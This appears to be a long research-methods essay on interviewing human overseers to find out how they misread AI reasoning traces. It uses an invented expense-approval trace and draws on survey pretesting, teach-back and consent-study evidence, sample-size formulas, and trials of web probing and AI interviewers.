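An overseer who took every "wait" in such a trace as a sign of a mistake would be wrong about seven times out of eight. An overseer also can't infer much from the absence of the word. Kou and colleagues looked at 18 training runs that started from models without the habit of writing "wait". In 17 of them the model still hardly ever wrote it after training, yet the median gain in accuracy across all 18 runs was 42.9 percentage points.

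The position of a "wait" also matters. *Oops, Wait* (2026) separates the "waits" that come before a jump in the probability of the model's answer from those that come after it. The earlier ones typically extend or reconsider the reasoning, as in "Wait, but actually", while the later ones double-check or restate a solution. A reader can't see the jump, so the wording only hints at which kind of "wait" it is.

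Much of a model's later checking changes nothing. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) reports that models often keep checking their work after reaching a first result, sometimes in redundant loops. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) uses "self-affirmation" for passages that look like reconsideration but only endorse the preceding reasoning.

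These phrases can still lead to useful reasoning. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), researchers added "Wait, let's check everything again" to the end of two models' traces on hard maths problems, and both models benefited from the extra reasoning. Because the researchers inserted the phrase, the experiment doesn't show how often a model's own "wait" leads to an improvement.

For each such phrase, the answer key should therefore record what the model did next, including what it compared and whether anything changed. Suppose the expense trace had one more line just before the approval: "Wait, let me verify the amount. The claim says 480 dollars, so that's right." The model has compared the claim only with itself, but an overseer could easily believe that it had checked the figure against a receipt or with the manager.

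### Ten probes for a reasoning trace

The proposed probes below use the expense trace with that extra line. We assume that the experiments on the model gave the same results for the longer trace as for the original: the step about the note had a large effect, and the step about the limit had little or none. The invented replies show how a coder would distinguish understanding from a lack of it.

| Probe | Reply that fits the answer key | Reply that counts as a misreading |
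|---|---|---|
| 1. What did you go on when you made your decision? | "I can't see that anyone confirmed the amount." | "The manager confirmed the 480 dollars." |
| 2. What would have had to be different for the model to refuse the claim? | "It would have had to leave the manager's note out of it." | "Only the amount. The note made no difference." |
| 3. Which steps, if any, could you take out without changing the model's decision? | "The one about the limit." | "The one about the note." |
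| 4. What part, if any, did the step about the limit play? | "Not much, I think." | "That's why the claim passed." |
| 5. What part, if any, did the step about the note play? | "The approval depended on it." | "None. The model had already decided." |
| 6. What does the trace tell you about the manager's note? | "It says what the purchase was for." | "The manager agreed the amount." |
| 7. What does "I can excuse the missing receipt" mean here? | "The rules allow it", or "The model is willing to let it go." | "The receipt turned up later." |
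| 8. What does "wait" tell you here? | "It went back over the amount." | "It found a mistake." |
| 9. What did the model do after writing "let me verify"? | "It repeated the figure on the claim." | "It checked the figure with the manager." |
| 10. What, if anything, does the trace leave open? | "Whether the manager confirmed the amount." | "Nothing. Someone has confirmed all of it." |

The order matters because the first three probes don't mention any particular step, while the fifth and sixth direct attention to the note. The last probe hints that something may be missing, so it has to come after the others. A team doesn't need to use all ten on every trace, and should leave out the second through fifth if it has no experimental evidence about influence.

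The words "if any" let an overseer say that no step mattered. Participants in the multiple-choice test by Levy and colleagues had to pick a step even if they had no idea. Levy and colleagues also point out that readers can miss an influence that exists or see one that doesn't. The fourth and fifth probes cover both errors.

Many unsatisfactory replies are not misreadings. "I can't tell" doesn't conflict with the key on any probe. Not knowing the rule about amounts is a gap in knowledge. If the overseer answers the third probe with "the one about the receipt", the coder can't score the answer, because the experiments tested only the steps about the limit and the note. The coder also leaves "signed it off" unscored until she has explained it.

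Probes about influence have a particular weakness, since an overseer may never have wondered what caused the approval until the interviewer asked. The interviewer can follow up neutrally with, "Is that something you thought while reading, or are you working it out now?" The overseer's answer is only another verbal report, but it gives the coder a reason to separate thoughts recalled from the reading from explanations worked out during the interview.

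The interviewer should also note whenever the overseer looks back at the trace before replying. The overseer might say, "The manager agreed the amount. Oh, no, it doesn't actually say that." The coder should record both the misreading and the correction, because the overseer might not have caught the mistake in her normal work, where nobody would have asked her about it.

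## Having overseers explain the reasoning in their own words

In paraphrase, the overseer restates the whole trace in her own words, and the interviewer can compare her version with the answer key. Because she, not the interviewer, decides what to include, paraphrase can expose a misreading that nobody thought to write a probe for. But the result depends partly on how well she explains things, and explaining may change what she thinks.

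### Paraphrase in survey pretests

Willis's CDC-based guide treats paraphrase as one kind of probe, in which the interviewer asks, "Can you repeat the question in your own words?" One of its examples is a survey question about whether anyone in the household had received "vocational rehabilitation services". People found the question long and technical, and some thought the term meant any kind of physical therapy. Someone who thought so could answer "yes" without hesitation after treatment for a bad back. The researchers suggested changing "vocational" to "job" and splitting the question in two.

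An interviewer might say to an overseer, "Tell me how the model got to its decision, as you'd tell a colleague who hasn't seen this claim." Imagining that colleague gives her a reason to be complete, and the wording doesn't hint at any step in the model's reasoning.

Survey researchers have doubts about paraphrasing. Prüfer and Rexroth (2004) tried it in a 20-person pretest of the German General Social Survey and titled their report *Paraphrasing Can Be Dangerous*.

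### Teach-back in medicine

Doctors and nurses use a technique similar to paraphrase called teach-back, in which patients repeat instructions in their own words. If a patient gets something wrong, the doctor explains and asks again until the patient gets it right. The American Academy of Family Physicians suggests asking, "Just to be sure I was clear, how will you take your new medicine?" The opening words present the question as a check on the doctor's clarity, not the patient's ability. *Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* calls this a framing statement and suggests that it may reduce stigma. An interviewer could similarly tell an overseer, "I'd like to find out how this reasoning comes across."

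Many people who need to check understanding use weaker methods than asking for an explanation. In *An evaluation of the process of informed consent*, 88% of research staff said they confirmed participants' understanding, but most did so by asking whether participants had any questions. Participants who misunderstand but feel confident won't have any. Only 35% of staff used teach-back, which means asking participants to explain the information in their own words.

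The evidence that teach-back improves understanding is mixed. Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı (2026), in *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare*, reviewed nine randomised trials with 1,299 participants. The best-supported benefit was that caregivers measured children's medicine more accurately. However, they had usually also received other help, such as picture-based instructions and demonstrations, so teach-back may not have caused the improvement. In one trial that came closer to isolating its effect, 85 caregivers learned from visual aids how much fluoride toothpaste to use, some with teach-back and some without. The groups did not differ significantly in how far they were from the right amount. Şenol and colleagues also cite a 2026 meta-analysis of trials in adults, which found no consistent effect on knowledge.

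*The impact of nursing intervention based on teach-back method on self-management behavior* reports more favourable results. Of the 105 patients who had teach-back after surgery, 96% mastered at least the basics of what nurses taught them, compared with 89% of the 105 who had routine care.

None of these results shows how well teach-back detects misunderstanding. The researchers assessed people after clinicians had corrected their mistakes, so a good score could mean that teach-back had exposed many errors or that there were few to begin with. To measure detection, a researcher would have to record each patient's first attempt and compare it with independent evidence of what the patient believed. An overseer study uses paraphrasing only to detect misunderstanding, so the interviewer should not correct any mistakes until the session is over.

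### Own-words answers in consent studies

Some studies of informed consent come closer to testing paraphrase as a measurement, because they compare it with other ways of checking the same knowledge. In *Comparison of Closed-Ended, Open-Ended, and Perceived Informed Consent Comprehension Measures*, MacQueen, Chen and colleagues (2014) had a research assistant read a consent form for an imaginary trial of an HIV prevention pill to each of 80 women in Tanzania. Half of the women, chosen at random, judged 39 statements about the trial as true or false. The other half described the trial in their own words, and the interviewer ticked off which of the same 39 points they mentioned.

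The true/false group averaged 32.4 points and the own-words group 23.8. Afterwards, the women in both groups rated about 34 of the 39 points as easy to understand, so their own impressions didn't reflect the difference.

Guessing could explain much of that gap. If a woman knew *k* of the points and guessed the rest, she would get about half of her guesses right, so

*k* + (39 − *k*)/2 = 32.4

which gives *k* = 25.8. That is only two points more than the other group managed in their own words. The calculation assumes that the women either knew a point or guessed blindly, which is too simple, but it shows that a true/false score can make understanding look much better than it is.

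Own-words scores can also understate comprehension. The gap between the two groups was widest for the trial's benefits, where the own-words group mentioned 3.6 of eight points and the true/false group got 6.6 right. The interviewer asked one broad question about benefits, with a few follow-ups, while each true/false statement reminded the listener of a separate point. There was almost no gap on whether taking part was voluntary, where the interviewer asked a separate open question about each of the three points. Some women may have understood the benefits but not thought to list them all. MacQueen and colleagues also warn that shyness about speaking could make comprehension look worse than it was.

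In *A mixed-methods assessment of understanding (AoU) tool for AIDS vaccine trials*, Lindegger, Quayle and colleagues (2012) gave each of 35 adults in southern Africa both closed and open questions. On the risk of a false positive HIV test, the average score was 0.84 out of 1 with closed questions and 0.4 with open ones. The researchers conclude that the open questions measure understanding better. But for three of the four concepts they tested, open scores were more closely related to years of education than closed scores were. This may be because more educated people understood more, or because they were better at explaining what they understood.

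### Repeating the words and struggling for them

An overseer can repeat the wording of a trace without grasping it. Suppose she has just read the expense trace and is asked to restate it:

> The claim was under the limit. There was no receipt, but a manager's note explained that it was for a client visit, so the missing receipt could be excused.

The overseer's paraphrase doesn't conflict with the answer key, and nearly all of it comes from the trace. She could have given the same paraphrase whether she knew that the note gave only the purpose of the purchase or thought that a manager who "explained" an expense had also confirmed the amount.

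Her colleague understands the trace but explains it badly:

> It's the boss thing. With the, you know, he'd put what it was. So it didn't bother about the other bit.

The overseer has noticed that the manager said "what it was" and that the model disregarded something because of it, but he hasn't named the receipt. An interviewer in a hurry might mistakenly record that he was confused.

Taking the trace away before the overseer explains it makes copying harder, but it also tests her memory, and in her real work she could look back at the trace. She should therefore explain it first from memory and then again with the trace in view, as she does when she reports her thoughts after a silent reading.

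Another remedy is to ban the ambiguous words. The interviewer might ask, "Could you put that another way, without 'explained' or 'excused'?" The overseer then has to choose between something like "said what it was for" and "vouched for it", which helps show which meaning she had in mind. The interviewer has to wait until after her free account to ask this, because naming the words draws attention to the step they came from. Ordinary words such as "receipt" should stay allowed, since banning them would make the task harder for people like her colleague without revealing anything about the trace.

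Asking about a changed case helps with both problems, since the answer isn't in the text and can be short. The interviewer can reuse a case from a prediction test, such as the 480-dollar claim with no note and no receipt, and ask, "What would the model decide here, and why?" An overseer who thinks the limit decided the original claim will probably say, "The same, it's under the limit." Her colleague who understands the reasoning but struggles to explain it can say, "No chance. Nobody's said what it's for." Unlike an ordinary prediction test, this question is mainly about the reasoning.

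Educators already distinguish repeating from understanding. *A Learning Approach for Increasing AI Literacy Via XAI in Informal Settings*, by Sneirson, Chai and Howley, applies Bloom's taxonomy, a standard classification of learning goals, to explanations of AI. It places recalling under remembering, but paraphrasing and extrapolating under understanding. People can be much better at recalling information than at understanding it. In *Video consent is preferred over written informed consent in pediatric rheumatology research*, participants answered about 90% of the factual questions correctly, but only about 35% of participants correctly answered the one question that required an inference. With only one such question, though, it is hard to know whether participants struggled with inference or the question was just difficult.

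A second changed case can test what the overseer thinks the note covered. This time the note reads "Client visit, 480 dollars, agreed", and the interviewer asks whether that would affect her decision. If she says no, she may have believed that the original note already confirmed the amount, or she may not know that the rules require the manager to confirm it. The interviewer can find out which by asking her what the rules say about missing receipts. This case has to come last because it shows her what the original note lacked.

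### What explaining does to the explainer

People may also revise their view of what they know as they explain it, which complicates the use of paraphrase. *Human-centric Explanation Facilities* (Chromik, 2021) summarises experiments by Rozenblit and Keil (2002) in which people lowered their ratings of how well they understood devices and natural phenomena after trying to explain them or answering questions about them. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. It is stronger for knowledge of how things work than for facts, procedures or the plots of films.

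One suggested cause is that people who can name the parts of a system assume they know how the whole works. An overseer who can name the limit, the receipt and the note may feel that she knows how they led to the approval. Knowing what is written in the trace is more like knowing the plot of a story. If the comparison holds, explaining should shake her confidence less about what was written in the steps than about which step mattered.

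Explaining the reasoning in their own words may not weaken overseers' misreadings at all. People lose the illusion of understanding when they run out of things to say, but an overseer who wrongly believes that the manager confirmed the 480 dollars doesn't run out, because that belief fills the gap in her explanation. She can give a complete, confident explanation and feel surer of it afterwards.

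Chromik and four colleagues looked for the illusion in people using AI explanations. Participants played private lenders on an invented loan platform, where a model predicted each applicant's risk of default. A table showed 16 applications, with coloured cells marking which details had raised or lowered the predicted risk. After exploring the table, participants wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model made its predictions, then answered eight test questions and saw their results. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 after each stage. Forty people took part on a video call with a moderator, and 107 took part alone online.

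| Average rating of own understanding | With a moderator | Alone online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | Not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing their own explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering the test questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Writing an explanation lowered the ratings significantly only in the moderated group, where 48% of people gave themselves a lower score than before, compared with 25% online. The moderated group spent about 11 minutes writing and the online group about seven, so a hurried explanation may not make people doubt themselves. But the groups also differed in other ways, since the moderated participants came from a university mailing list and the others were online workers.

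On the test, the moderated group averaged 2.85 correct answers out of eight and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. So even after writing their explanations, most people probably still overrated their understanding. Some of the six participants who thought aloud had turned what they saw into simple rules that are easy to remember and paraphrase fluently, such as "self-employed in rural areas are high risk", and missed that another detail also mattered.

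A lower rating shows that someone has become less confident, but they may not have corrected a mistake. Research on self-explanation, in which learners explain material to themselves, suggests that explaining can also help people do so. According to Chromik, this research finds that explaining, whether spontaneously or at an instructor's request, gives people a more realistic idea of what they understand and may refine the understanding itself. Fox, Ericsson and Best's meta-analysis of think-aloud studies similarly found that people performed better when researchers asked them for explanations.

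People who explain reasoning in their own words may correct their misreadings as they speak, which is useful in teaching but makes the misreadings harder for a researcher to measure. An overseer who has released a payment might say, "The manager confirmed the, well, he said what it was for." A coder who kept only the end of that sentence would credit her with an understanding she didn't have when she released the payment.

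### Where paraphrase belongs in the interview

Both the paraphrase and the probes should come after the overseer has decided on the claim. The paraphrase should come before any probe that mentions a step, because such a probe would give her material for her account. The changed cases come after the probes. Her first paraphrase counts as the measurement, even if she then corrects it.

Even in this order, paraphrasing may improve her replies to the probes. A team can estimate this effect by randomly assigning some overseers to skip the paraphrase and go straight from the decision to the probes. If a smaller share of those who paraphrased say that the manager agreed the amount, explaining the reasoning probably corrected some misreadings.

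Paraphrasing one claim may also change how an overseer reads the next, since she expects to have to explain it. It is therefore safer to ask for a paraphrase only on the last claim or two. The team can vary which claims come last to collect paraphrases of all of them.

### A scoring rubric for the expense trace

Felder and colleagues graded people's summaries of a model's strategy with a single mark out of two. Such a mark can't show whether someone left a point out or got it wrong. The rubric proposed here breaks the original four-step trace into five elements and marks each as matching the answer key, missing or conflicting with it. The two paraphrases are invented. One overseer is fluent:

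> The model ran the usual fraud checks and approved the claim because it was within the limit. There was no receipt, but the manager had confirmed the 480 dollars, so that was only a formality.

The other is hesitant:

> It's, um, four hundred and something, so under, that's fine. And there's no, what do you call it, the slip. But the boss put what it was for, the client thing, so it sort of let that go. I don't think it would've gone through otherwise.

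| Element | Correct reading | Fluent overseer | Hesitant overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | The claim was under it | Matches | Matches |
| Receipt | There wasn't one | Matches | Matches: "the slip" |
| Note | It gave the purpose of the purchase | Conflicts: "confirmed the 480 dollars" | Matches: "what it was for" |
| Basis of the approval | Mainly the note, with little or no effect from the limit | Conflicts: "because it was within the limit" | Matches: "I don't think it would've gone through otherwise" |
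| Other additions | None | Conflicts: "the usual fraud checks" | Matches |

A team that has not run experiments on the model should leave out the fourth element.

The rubric includes the last element because readers often fill in what an explanation leaves out. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who learns that lower blood pressure and more exercise would reduce their predicted risk of a heart attack. That person may conclude that blood pressure and exercise were the most important factors in the prediction, although the explanation doesn't say so and cholesterol mattered more. The coder marks an addition under this element only if it isn't already marked elsewhere, so the mistake about the note counts once.

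The coder should keep the pattern of marks instead of adding them up. A third overseer might say only, "There wasn't a receipt, but it let it through." He matches the key on two elements, the receipt and adding nothing, which gives him the same total as the fluent overseer. But his other three elements are missing, while hers conflict with the key. He may have understood everything and seen no need to say it, as perhaps some of the women in Tanzania did. The interviewer can ask every overseer "Anything else?" once and use the probes to explore any remaining gaps.

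## Choosing participants, their number and the interview format

Interviews can reveal only how the participants misread the traces they are shown. A study team therefore has to decide whom to interview, how many people it needs and which traces to show them. It may also question whether it needs a human interviewer, since written questions or an AI interviewer would cost much less.

### Working overseers, experts and crowd workers

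A team that wants to know how a company's overseers read expense traces should, if possible, interview the people who release payments there. They know the rules and have habits that outsiders lack, and those habits can cause misreadings as well as prevent them. If managers nearly always confirm the amount in their notes, an experienced overseer may read a confirmation into a note that lacks one, while an outsider reads the note correctly.

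There may be only a dozen such people, and some will worry that their employer will hear about their mistakes. Accountants from other companies are easier to find. Interviews with them can show whether someone with the right knowledge can follow a trace, but not how an overseer reads it after approving forty claims that morning.

Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, are the easiest to recruit. According to *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), most studies of AI explanations use non-experts, and many use crowd workers, who often want to finish quickly and may interact less with a system than other people. If several crowd workers think the manager's note confirms the amount, the team knows that the wording allows this reading and can look for it among overseers, but doesn't yet know how many overseers, if any, read the note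 that way.

The same review recommends that researchers report what participants know about the subject, AI and data analysis, using details such as their role and years of experience. A crowd worker may audit expenses for a living, in which case her interview would be better evidence about experts than about the general public.

### Choosing the traces

Every trace needs an answer key, and the experiments that establish influence require substantial resources, so a study can use only a few traces, but they should not all be short. Four of the nine experienced users whom Chen and colleagues surveyed had trouble connecting premises to conclusions when a model corrected itself, branched or revised earlier steps. The four-step expense trace contains no corrections, branches or revisions. A team could pair it with a longer trace that contains some of these but reaches the same decision on a similar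 claim.

The claims should be hard enough that the overseer needs the trace, because if she can decide by glancing at the claim, she may never read the reasoning closely. The claims should also be easy enough for her to find any error using the claim file and the rules.

Some of the model's decisions should be right and others wrong, so that an overseer can't do well by rejecting everything. At least one flawed trace should leave out something important, since readers found missing steps harder to spot than contradictions or invented details. The team shouldn't rely on an AI model to confirm that the other traces are complete. When Park and colleagues gave the same kinds of flawed reasoning to six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, omissions were also the hardest errors for the models to detect.

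If time allows, every overseer should read every trace. If a team splits 30 overseers into three groups of ten and gives each group different traces, each trace has only ten readers, so the calculation below should use ten.

### The chance of seeing a misreading

Researchers often choose a sample size by copying earlier studies. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) counts a sample size as justified only if the researchers took a step before collecting data to ensure it was adequate. Blair and Conrad's *Sample Size for Cognitive Interview Pretesting* (2011) provides a formula that a team can use to do this for cognitive interviews.

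Let *p* be the proportion of people who have a particular misreading, and *d* the probability that the interview detects it in someone who has it. A single interview then reveals the misreading with probability *dp* and fails to reveal it with probability 1 − *dp*. If the interviews are independent, the probability that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *dp*)ⁿ. The probability of seeing the misreading at least once is therefore

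*P* = 1 − (1 − *dp*)ⁿ

To find the number of interviews needed for a chosen *P*, rearrange this as (1 − *dp*)ⁿ = 1 − *P* and take logarithms of both sides:

*n* = log(1 − *P*) / log(1 − *dp*)

Suppose 20% of overseers believe that the manager confirmed the 480 dollars, and the interview detects this belief half the time. Then *dp* is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and the chance of detecting the misreading at least once in 15 interviews is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or 79%. For a 95% chance, the formula gives log 0.05 / log 0.9 = 28.4, so the team needs 29 interviews.

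The table gives the number of interviews needed in other cases, rounded up.

| Share of overseers with the misreading | How often the interview detects it | For an 80% chance of seeing it | For a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Half the time | 64 | 119 |
| 5% | 90% of the time | 35 | 66 |
| 10% | Half the time | 32 | 59 |
| 10% | 90% of the time | 18 | 32 |
| 20% | Half the time | 16 | 29 |
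| 20% | 90% of the time | 9 | 16 |

These numbers are best calculated from the formula, because some of those printed in the paper are slightly off. If a problem affects 5% of people and always shows up when they are interviewed, a 90% chance of finding it takes 45 interviews by the formula, but the printed figure is 48.

Better detection (a higher *d*) nearly halves the number of interviews, and a team can partly control it. An interview that relies on visible signs of trouble will have a low *d* for confident misreadings, and asking every overseer the same scripted probes should raise it. Blair and Conrad cite evidence that more educated people give more useful verbal reports, but choosing overseers for their education could be counterproductive, because *p* would fall as *d* rose if those overseers also misread traces less often.

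The formula assumes a random sample and independent interviews. Overseers who trained together may either all share a misreading or all avoid it, so 15 people from one office reveal less about overseers elsewhere than 15 from different offices. Interviews can also stop being independent if the interviewer comes to expect a particular problem.

The 95% applies to a single misreading. If a trace can be misread in ten separate ways, each as common and as detectable as the misreading in the example, 29 interviews have only about a 62% chance of revealing all ten.

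### Ninety interviews with damaged questions

Blair and Conrad also tested the effect of sample size using real interviews. They took 60 questions from established surveys and reworded each one to cause at least one problem. Ten interviewers, who did not know what the flaws were, each interviewed nine people from around Ann Arbor, Michigan. They had people think aloud and then asked probes they had written themselves. Two coders working together identified 210 different problems in the 90 interviews.

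The researchers then simulated smaller studies by drawing random sets of interviews from the 90. Sets of five contained an average of about 47 problems, less than a quarter of the total. It took 20 interviews to find half of the problems and 50 to find 80%. The average number of different problems per interview fell from 9.3 in sets of five to 3.4 in sets of 50, but larger sets still revealed new ones.

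Small sets of interviews found proportionally more of the serious problems, but even with 25 interviews, about a fifth of the most serious problems had less than an even chance of appearing. Three experts rated how often each problem would occur in a real survey and how badly it would distort the answers. Their ratings of overall seriousness agreed only weakly (an average correlation of 0.23), so the label "serious" is rough.

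The total of 210 is also somewhat uncertain. With 85 interviews, 30% of the problems were missing from at least one of the simulated studies. A set that large would almost never miss a problem that three or more of the 90 people had, so nearly all of the missing problems must have appeared in just one or two interviews. Some are probably rare but real, while others may be false alarms, which also accumulate as a team does more interviews. The researchers knew which flaws they had planted, but they had no equally good way to check the other problems.

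### Willis's case for small samples

*The Effect of Sample Size on Cognitive Interview Findings*, an earlier report on the same experiment, cites Willis as saying that 5 to 15 interviews per round of testing are common. According to Blair and Conrad, Willis thinks such numbers are often sufficient because cognitive interviews are not meant to produce statistics, a single interview can be enough to establish a finding, and careful selection of participants can make up for their small number.

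Blair and Conrad accept these points but argue that they don't settle how many interviews are needed. The rarer a problem is, the more interviews it takes to find, and nobody can know in advance whether it will turn up in the fifth interview or the fiftieth. Selecting participants carefully doesn't determine how many people of each kind are enough.

Willis's point about single interviews is especially strong when there is an answer key. If one overseer releases the payment and explains that the manager confirmed the 480 dollars, the team knows that the misreading occurs and can try a clearer display without waiting for a second case. But the point doesn't help when the interviews reveal no misreading. After 15 such interviews, *dp* could still plausibly be as high as 0.18, so with a detection rate of one half, as many as 36% of overseers could have the misreading.

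Willis is also describing a single round, and a team can do several. Suppose 20% of participants misread the text in the same way, and the probes in the first ten interviews detect the misreading in only 30% of those participants. The team then rewrites the probes, and they detect it in 60% of those participants in the next ten interviews. The chance of seeing the misreading at least once in the 20 interviews would be 85%, compared with 71% if the probes had stayed the same. Rewriting doesn't always help. When Blair and Conrad had their interviewers revise the probes after the first five interviews, the level of problem detection did not change significantly.

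### Estimating how common a misreading is

One clear case is enough to show that a misreading exists. To estimate how common it is, a team has to count the people who have it and those who don't, and small counts are very imprecise. If 3 of 15 overseers have the misreading, the true proportion could be anywhere from about 7% to 45%. For a proportion *q* and a margin of error *m*, the number of people needed is roughly

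*n* = 1.96² × *q*(1 − *q*) / *m*²

The team needs 246 people to estimate a proportion of about 20% to within five percentage points, more than eight times as many as it needs for a 95% chance of seeing the misreading at least once.

Even with 246 interviews, the team would get the wrong figure if it missed half of the cases. If 20% of overseers had the misreading, the team would detect it in about 10%, because the rate it observes is *dp*. Blair and Conrad note that researchers cannot measure *p* and *d* separately. A team running a small study should therefore report that it detected the misreading in 3 of 15 overseers, rather than that 20% of overseers have it.

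### Written probes online

Survey researchers can reach far more people by putting probes into an online questionnaire, a method they call web probing. The respondent answers a question and then types replies to one or more probes on the next page.

Lenzner and Neuert (2017), in *Pretesting Survey Questions Via Web Probing*, compared web probing with face-to-face interviews, using four questions on national identity and citizenship. They collected online answers from 508 people and held interviews with 20. Both methods uncovered nearly the same problems and led the researchers to recommend identical changes to the questions, but the proportion of people with each problem sometimes differed greatly between the two.

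| Problem | Face to face | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Did not know the term "civil disobedience" | 30% | 5% |
| Did not understand what the question about Germany's shortcomings was asking | 20% | 10% |
| Thought civil disobedience involved violence | 15% | 12% |
| Thought of all kinds of elections when the question meant national ones | 55% | 53% |
| Took "citizen of the world" to mean anyone who lives in it | 15% | 13% |

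The interviews revealed failures to understand more often than the written probes did (first two rows), but the two methods gave similar figures for misunderstandings (last three rows). Lenzner and Neuert suggest that people in interviews often said they were unsure of a term before explaining what they thought it meant, whereas the online form gave them nowhere to say so. If so, written probes may be better suited to detecting confident misreadings than confusion. The evidence is thin because each person interviewed face to face accounts for five percentage points.

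The identical recommendations are also less convincing than they seem, because the same two researchers analysed both sets of answers, and what they learned from one could have influenced how they read the other. But an earlier comparison by other researchers, *Comparing Cognitive Interviewing and Online Probing* (2016), also concluded that the methods complement each other, with interviews giving better answers and online studies compensating with larger samples.

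On average, 14% of the online replies were unusable because people skipped probes, wrote something too short or unintelligible, or copied definitions from the internet. Slides published by the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2023) also list the lack of follow-up to incomplete answers as a weakness. If an overseer typed that the manager "signed it off", the team couldn't ask her what she meant.

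More participants can make up for a method that misses more misreadings. If 5% of people have a misreading and an interview detects it in half of those who have it, 20 interviews have a 40% chance of revealing it at least once. With 200 written replies, the chance is 63% even if the probes detect it in only a tenth of those who have it. Few companies have 200 overseers, but a team could use written probes with a large group of outsiders to collect possible misreadings, then interview its own overseers to see which ones they share.

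### Interviews run by AI

An AI interviewer can follow up on an answer and still talk to hundreds of people. In *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,800 people to an online survey with no follow-up questions or to one of two versions with a chatbot. When the chatbot asked people to say more, their answers became more specific and gave more reasons, but not more complete or relevant. The conversation took about six minutes instead of three, and slightly more people dropped out at the first question.

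The other chatbot sorted each answer into a category and asked the respondent whether it had understood correctly. Respondents confirmed 92% to 96% of its categories, depending on the question. Human coders who read samples of the answers agreed with only 61% to 91%. Respondents should know best what they meant, so the coders may have been wrong in some cases. But the coders also judged that 10% to 40% of the answers fitted no category, while fewer than 5% of respondents chose "none of the above". Barari and colleagues conclude that people tend to agree with the chatbot. An AI interviewer in an overseer study should therefore never ask people to confirm its interpretation of their answers.

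Even open questions can affect what people say next. In *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025) asked 2,243 people about immigration and tariffs. Those who stated a position and then explained it to an AI interviewer gave more extreme answers when asked the same questions again. An overseer might likewise become more committed to her decision after explaining it, so the team should not treat a decision she gives after the interview as an independent measurement.

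Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Conversational Interviewing*, assigned 1,039 people in Germany to a study of AI interviews about migration but could analyse only 571. They lost about a quarter because they could not match interviews to survey records, and others dropped out, especially people who had to speak instead of type. People who spoke used about twice as many words as those who typed. Typed answers grew shorter after about the tenth exchange, which is a concern for a study that uses up to ten probes for each of several traces.

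The choice of model also mattered. When OpenAI released GPT-5 shortly before the study, Wuttke and colleagues tried it in place of GPT-4o, but it lost focus and asked too many questions, so they switched back. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, notes that changing the instructions can also greatly alter how such a system behaves, and finds the evidence on the quality of AI follow-up questions inconclusive. A team should test one model with one set of instructions and keep both unchanged through the last interview.

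It is unclear whether AI interviewers match human ones. Wuttke and colleagues cite studies in which AI interviewers performed about as well as student interviewers but collected less detailed material than experts did. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) reports on two studies that used a voice-based AI interviewer but does not test whether it matches a human one. Most of this research concerns opinions and experiences, where the interviewer has no correct answer to give away. In an overseer study, the AI interviewer should not have the answer key. It could ask the scripted probes and follow up only by repeating the overseer's words and asking what she meant.

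### Simulated participants

A team that is short of overseers might consider having an AI model play one. Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026), in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, tested a similar idea using 630 remarks that ten students made while thinking aloud as they solved chemistry problems. They gave GPT-4.1 what came before each remark and asked it to respond as a novice student.

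The model's remarks were longer than the students' and much more coherent. When one student said only "Two atoms", the model's version began "Alright, let me try to lay this out step by step" and gave a solution with several steps. Giving the model more information about the problem made its remarks slightly more similar to the students', but also even more coherent than the students' remarks.

The researchers also asked the model how likely students were to get each step right. Students got about 36% of the steps right, but the model's average estimate was 69%, rising to 83% when it had more information. Its estimates barely distinguished the steps students got right from those they got wrong.

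GPT-4.1 is an old model, and Borchers and colleagues deliberately kept their instructions simple. A newer model, or one trained on real think-aloud recordings, might sound more like a student. But even if a model sounded like an overseer, its output would not be evidence of what overseers believe. In the invented think-aloud session, the clues were the words "signed it off" and nine seconds of silence. A model that writes a smooth explanation leaves out such clues. If it does produce a misreading, the team would still have to interview people to find out whether anyone shares it.

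Models can be more useful for checking the materials before the interviews begin. In *LLMs for survey pretesting* (2026), researchers planted problems in 20 survey questions, and the best method of simulating cognitive testing with models found 75% of the problems, with few false positives. Checking a questionnaire of that length took less than an hour and cost a few dollars. The results depended heavily on the model and its instructions. Structured instructions worked well with open-weight models but poorly with the commercial model tested. A team should therefore test a model on probes with known faults before using it to look for ambiguous or leading probes.

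## Coding the transcripts for misreadings

After the interviews, the team has to decide which of the overseers' recorded remarks about traces show a misreading. Survey researchers often make this kind of decision by impression, and a second researcher may form a different impression. Conrad, in *Reaction to Kristen Miller's Cognitive Interviewing*, calls the usual analysis of such interviews "largely a black box". Coding replaces the overall impression with a decision about each remark, which someone else can make independently.

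### From a reply to a code

Coders first divide each transcript into statements small enough to be right or wrong on their own. Suppose an overseer says of the expense claim, "It was under the limit, so it went through, and the manager had agreed the amount." Her reply contains three statements: the expense was under the limit, the limit was the reason for the approval, and the manager had agreed the amount. The first is correct, and the other two conflict with the answer key. A single code for the whole reply would not show which statements were correct.

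One person should divide the replies into units before anyone codes them, because coders who divide a reply differently can't compare their results. For each unit, a coder then looks up the matching entry in the answer key and assigns one code.

A second coder works through the same units without seeing the first coder's decisions. Removing the overseer's final decision from the coders' transcripts also helps, because a coder who knows that the overseer released the payment may be more likely to code "signed it off" as a misreading.

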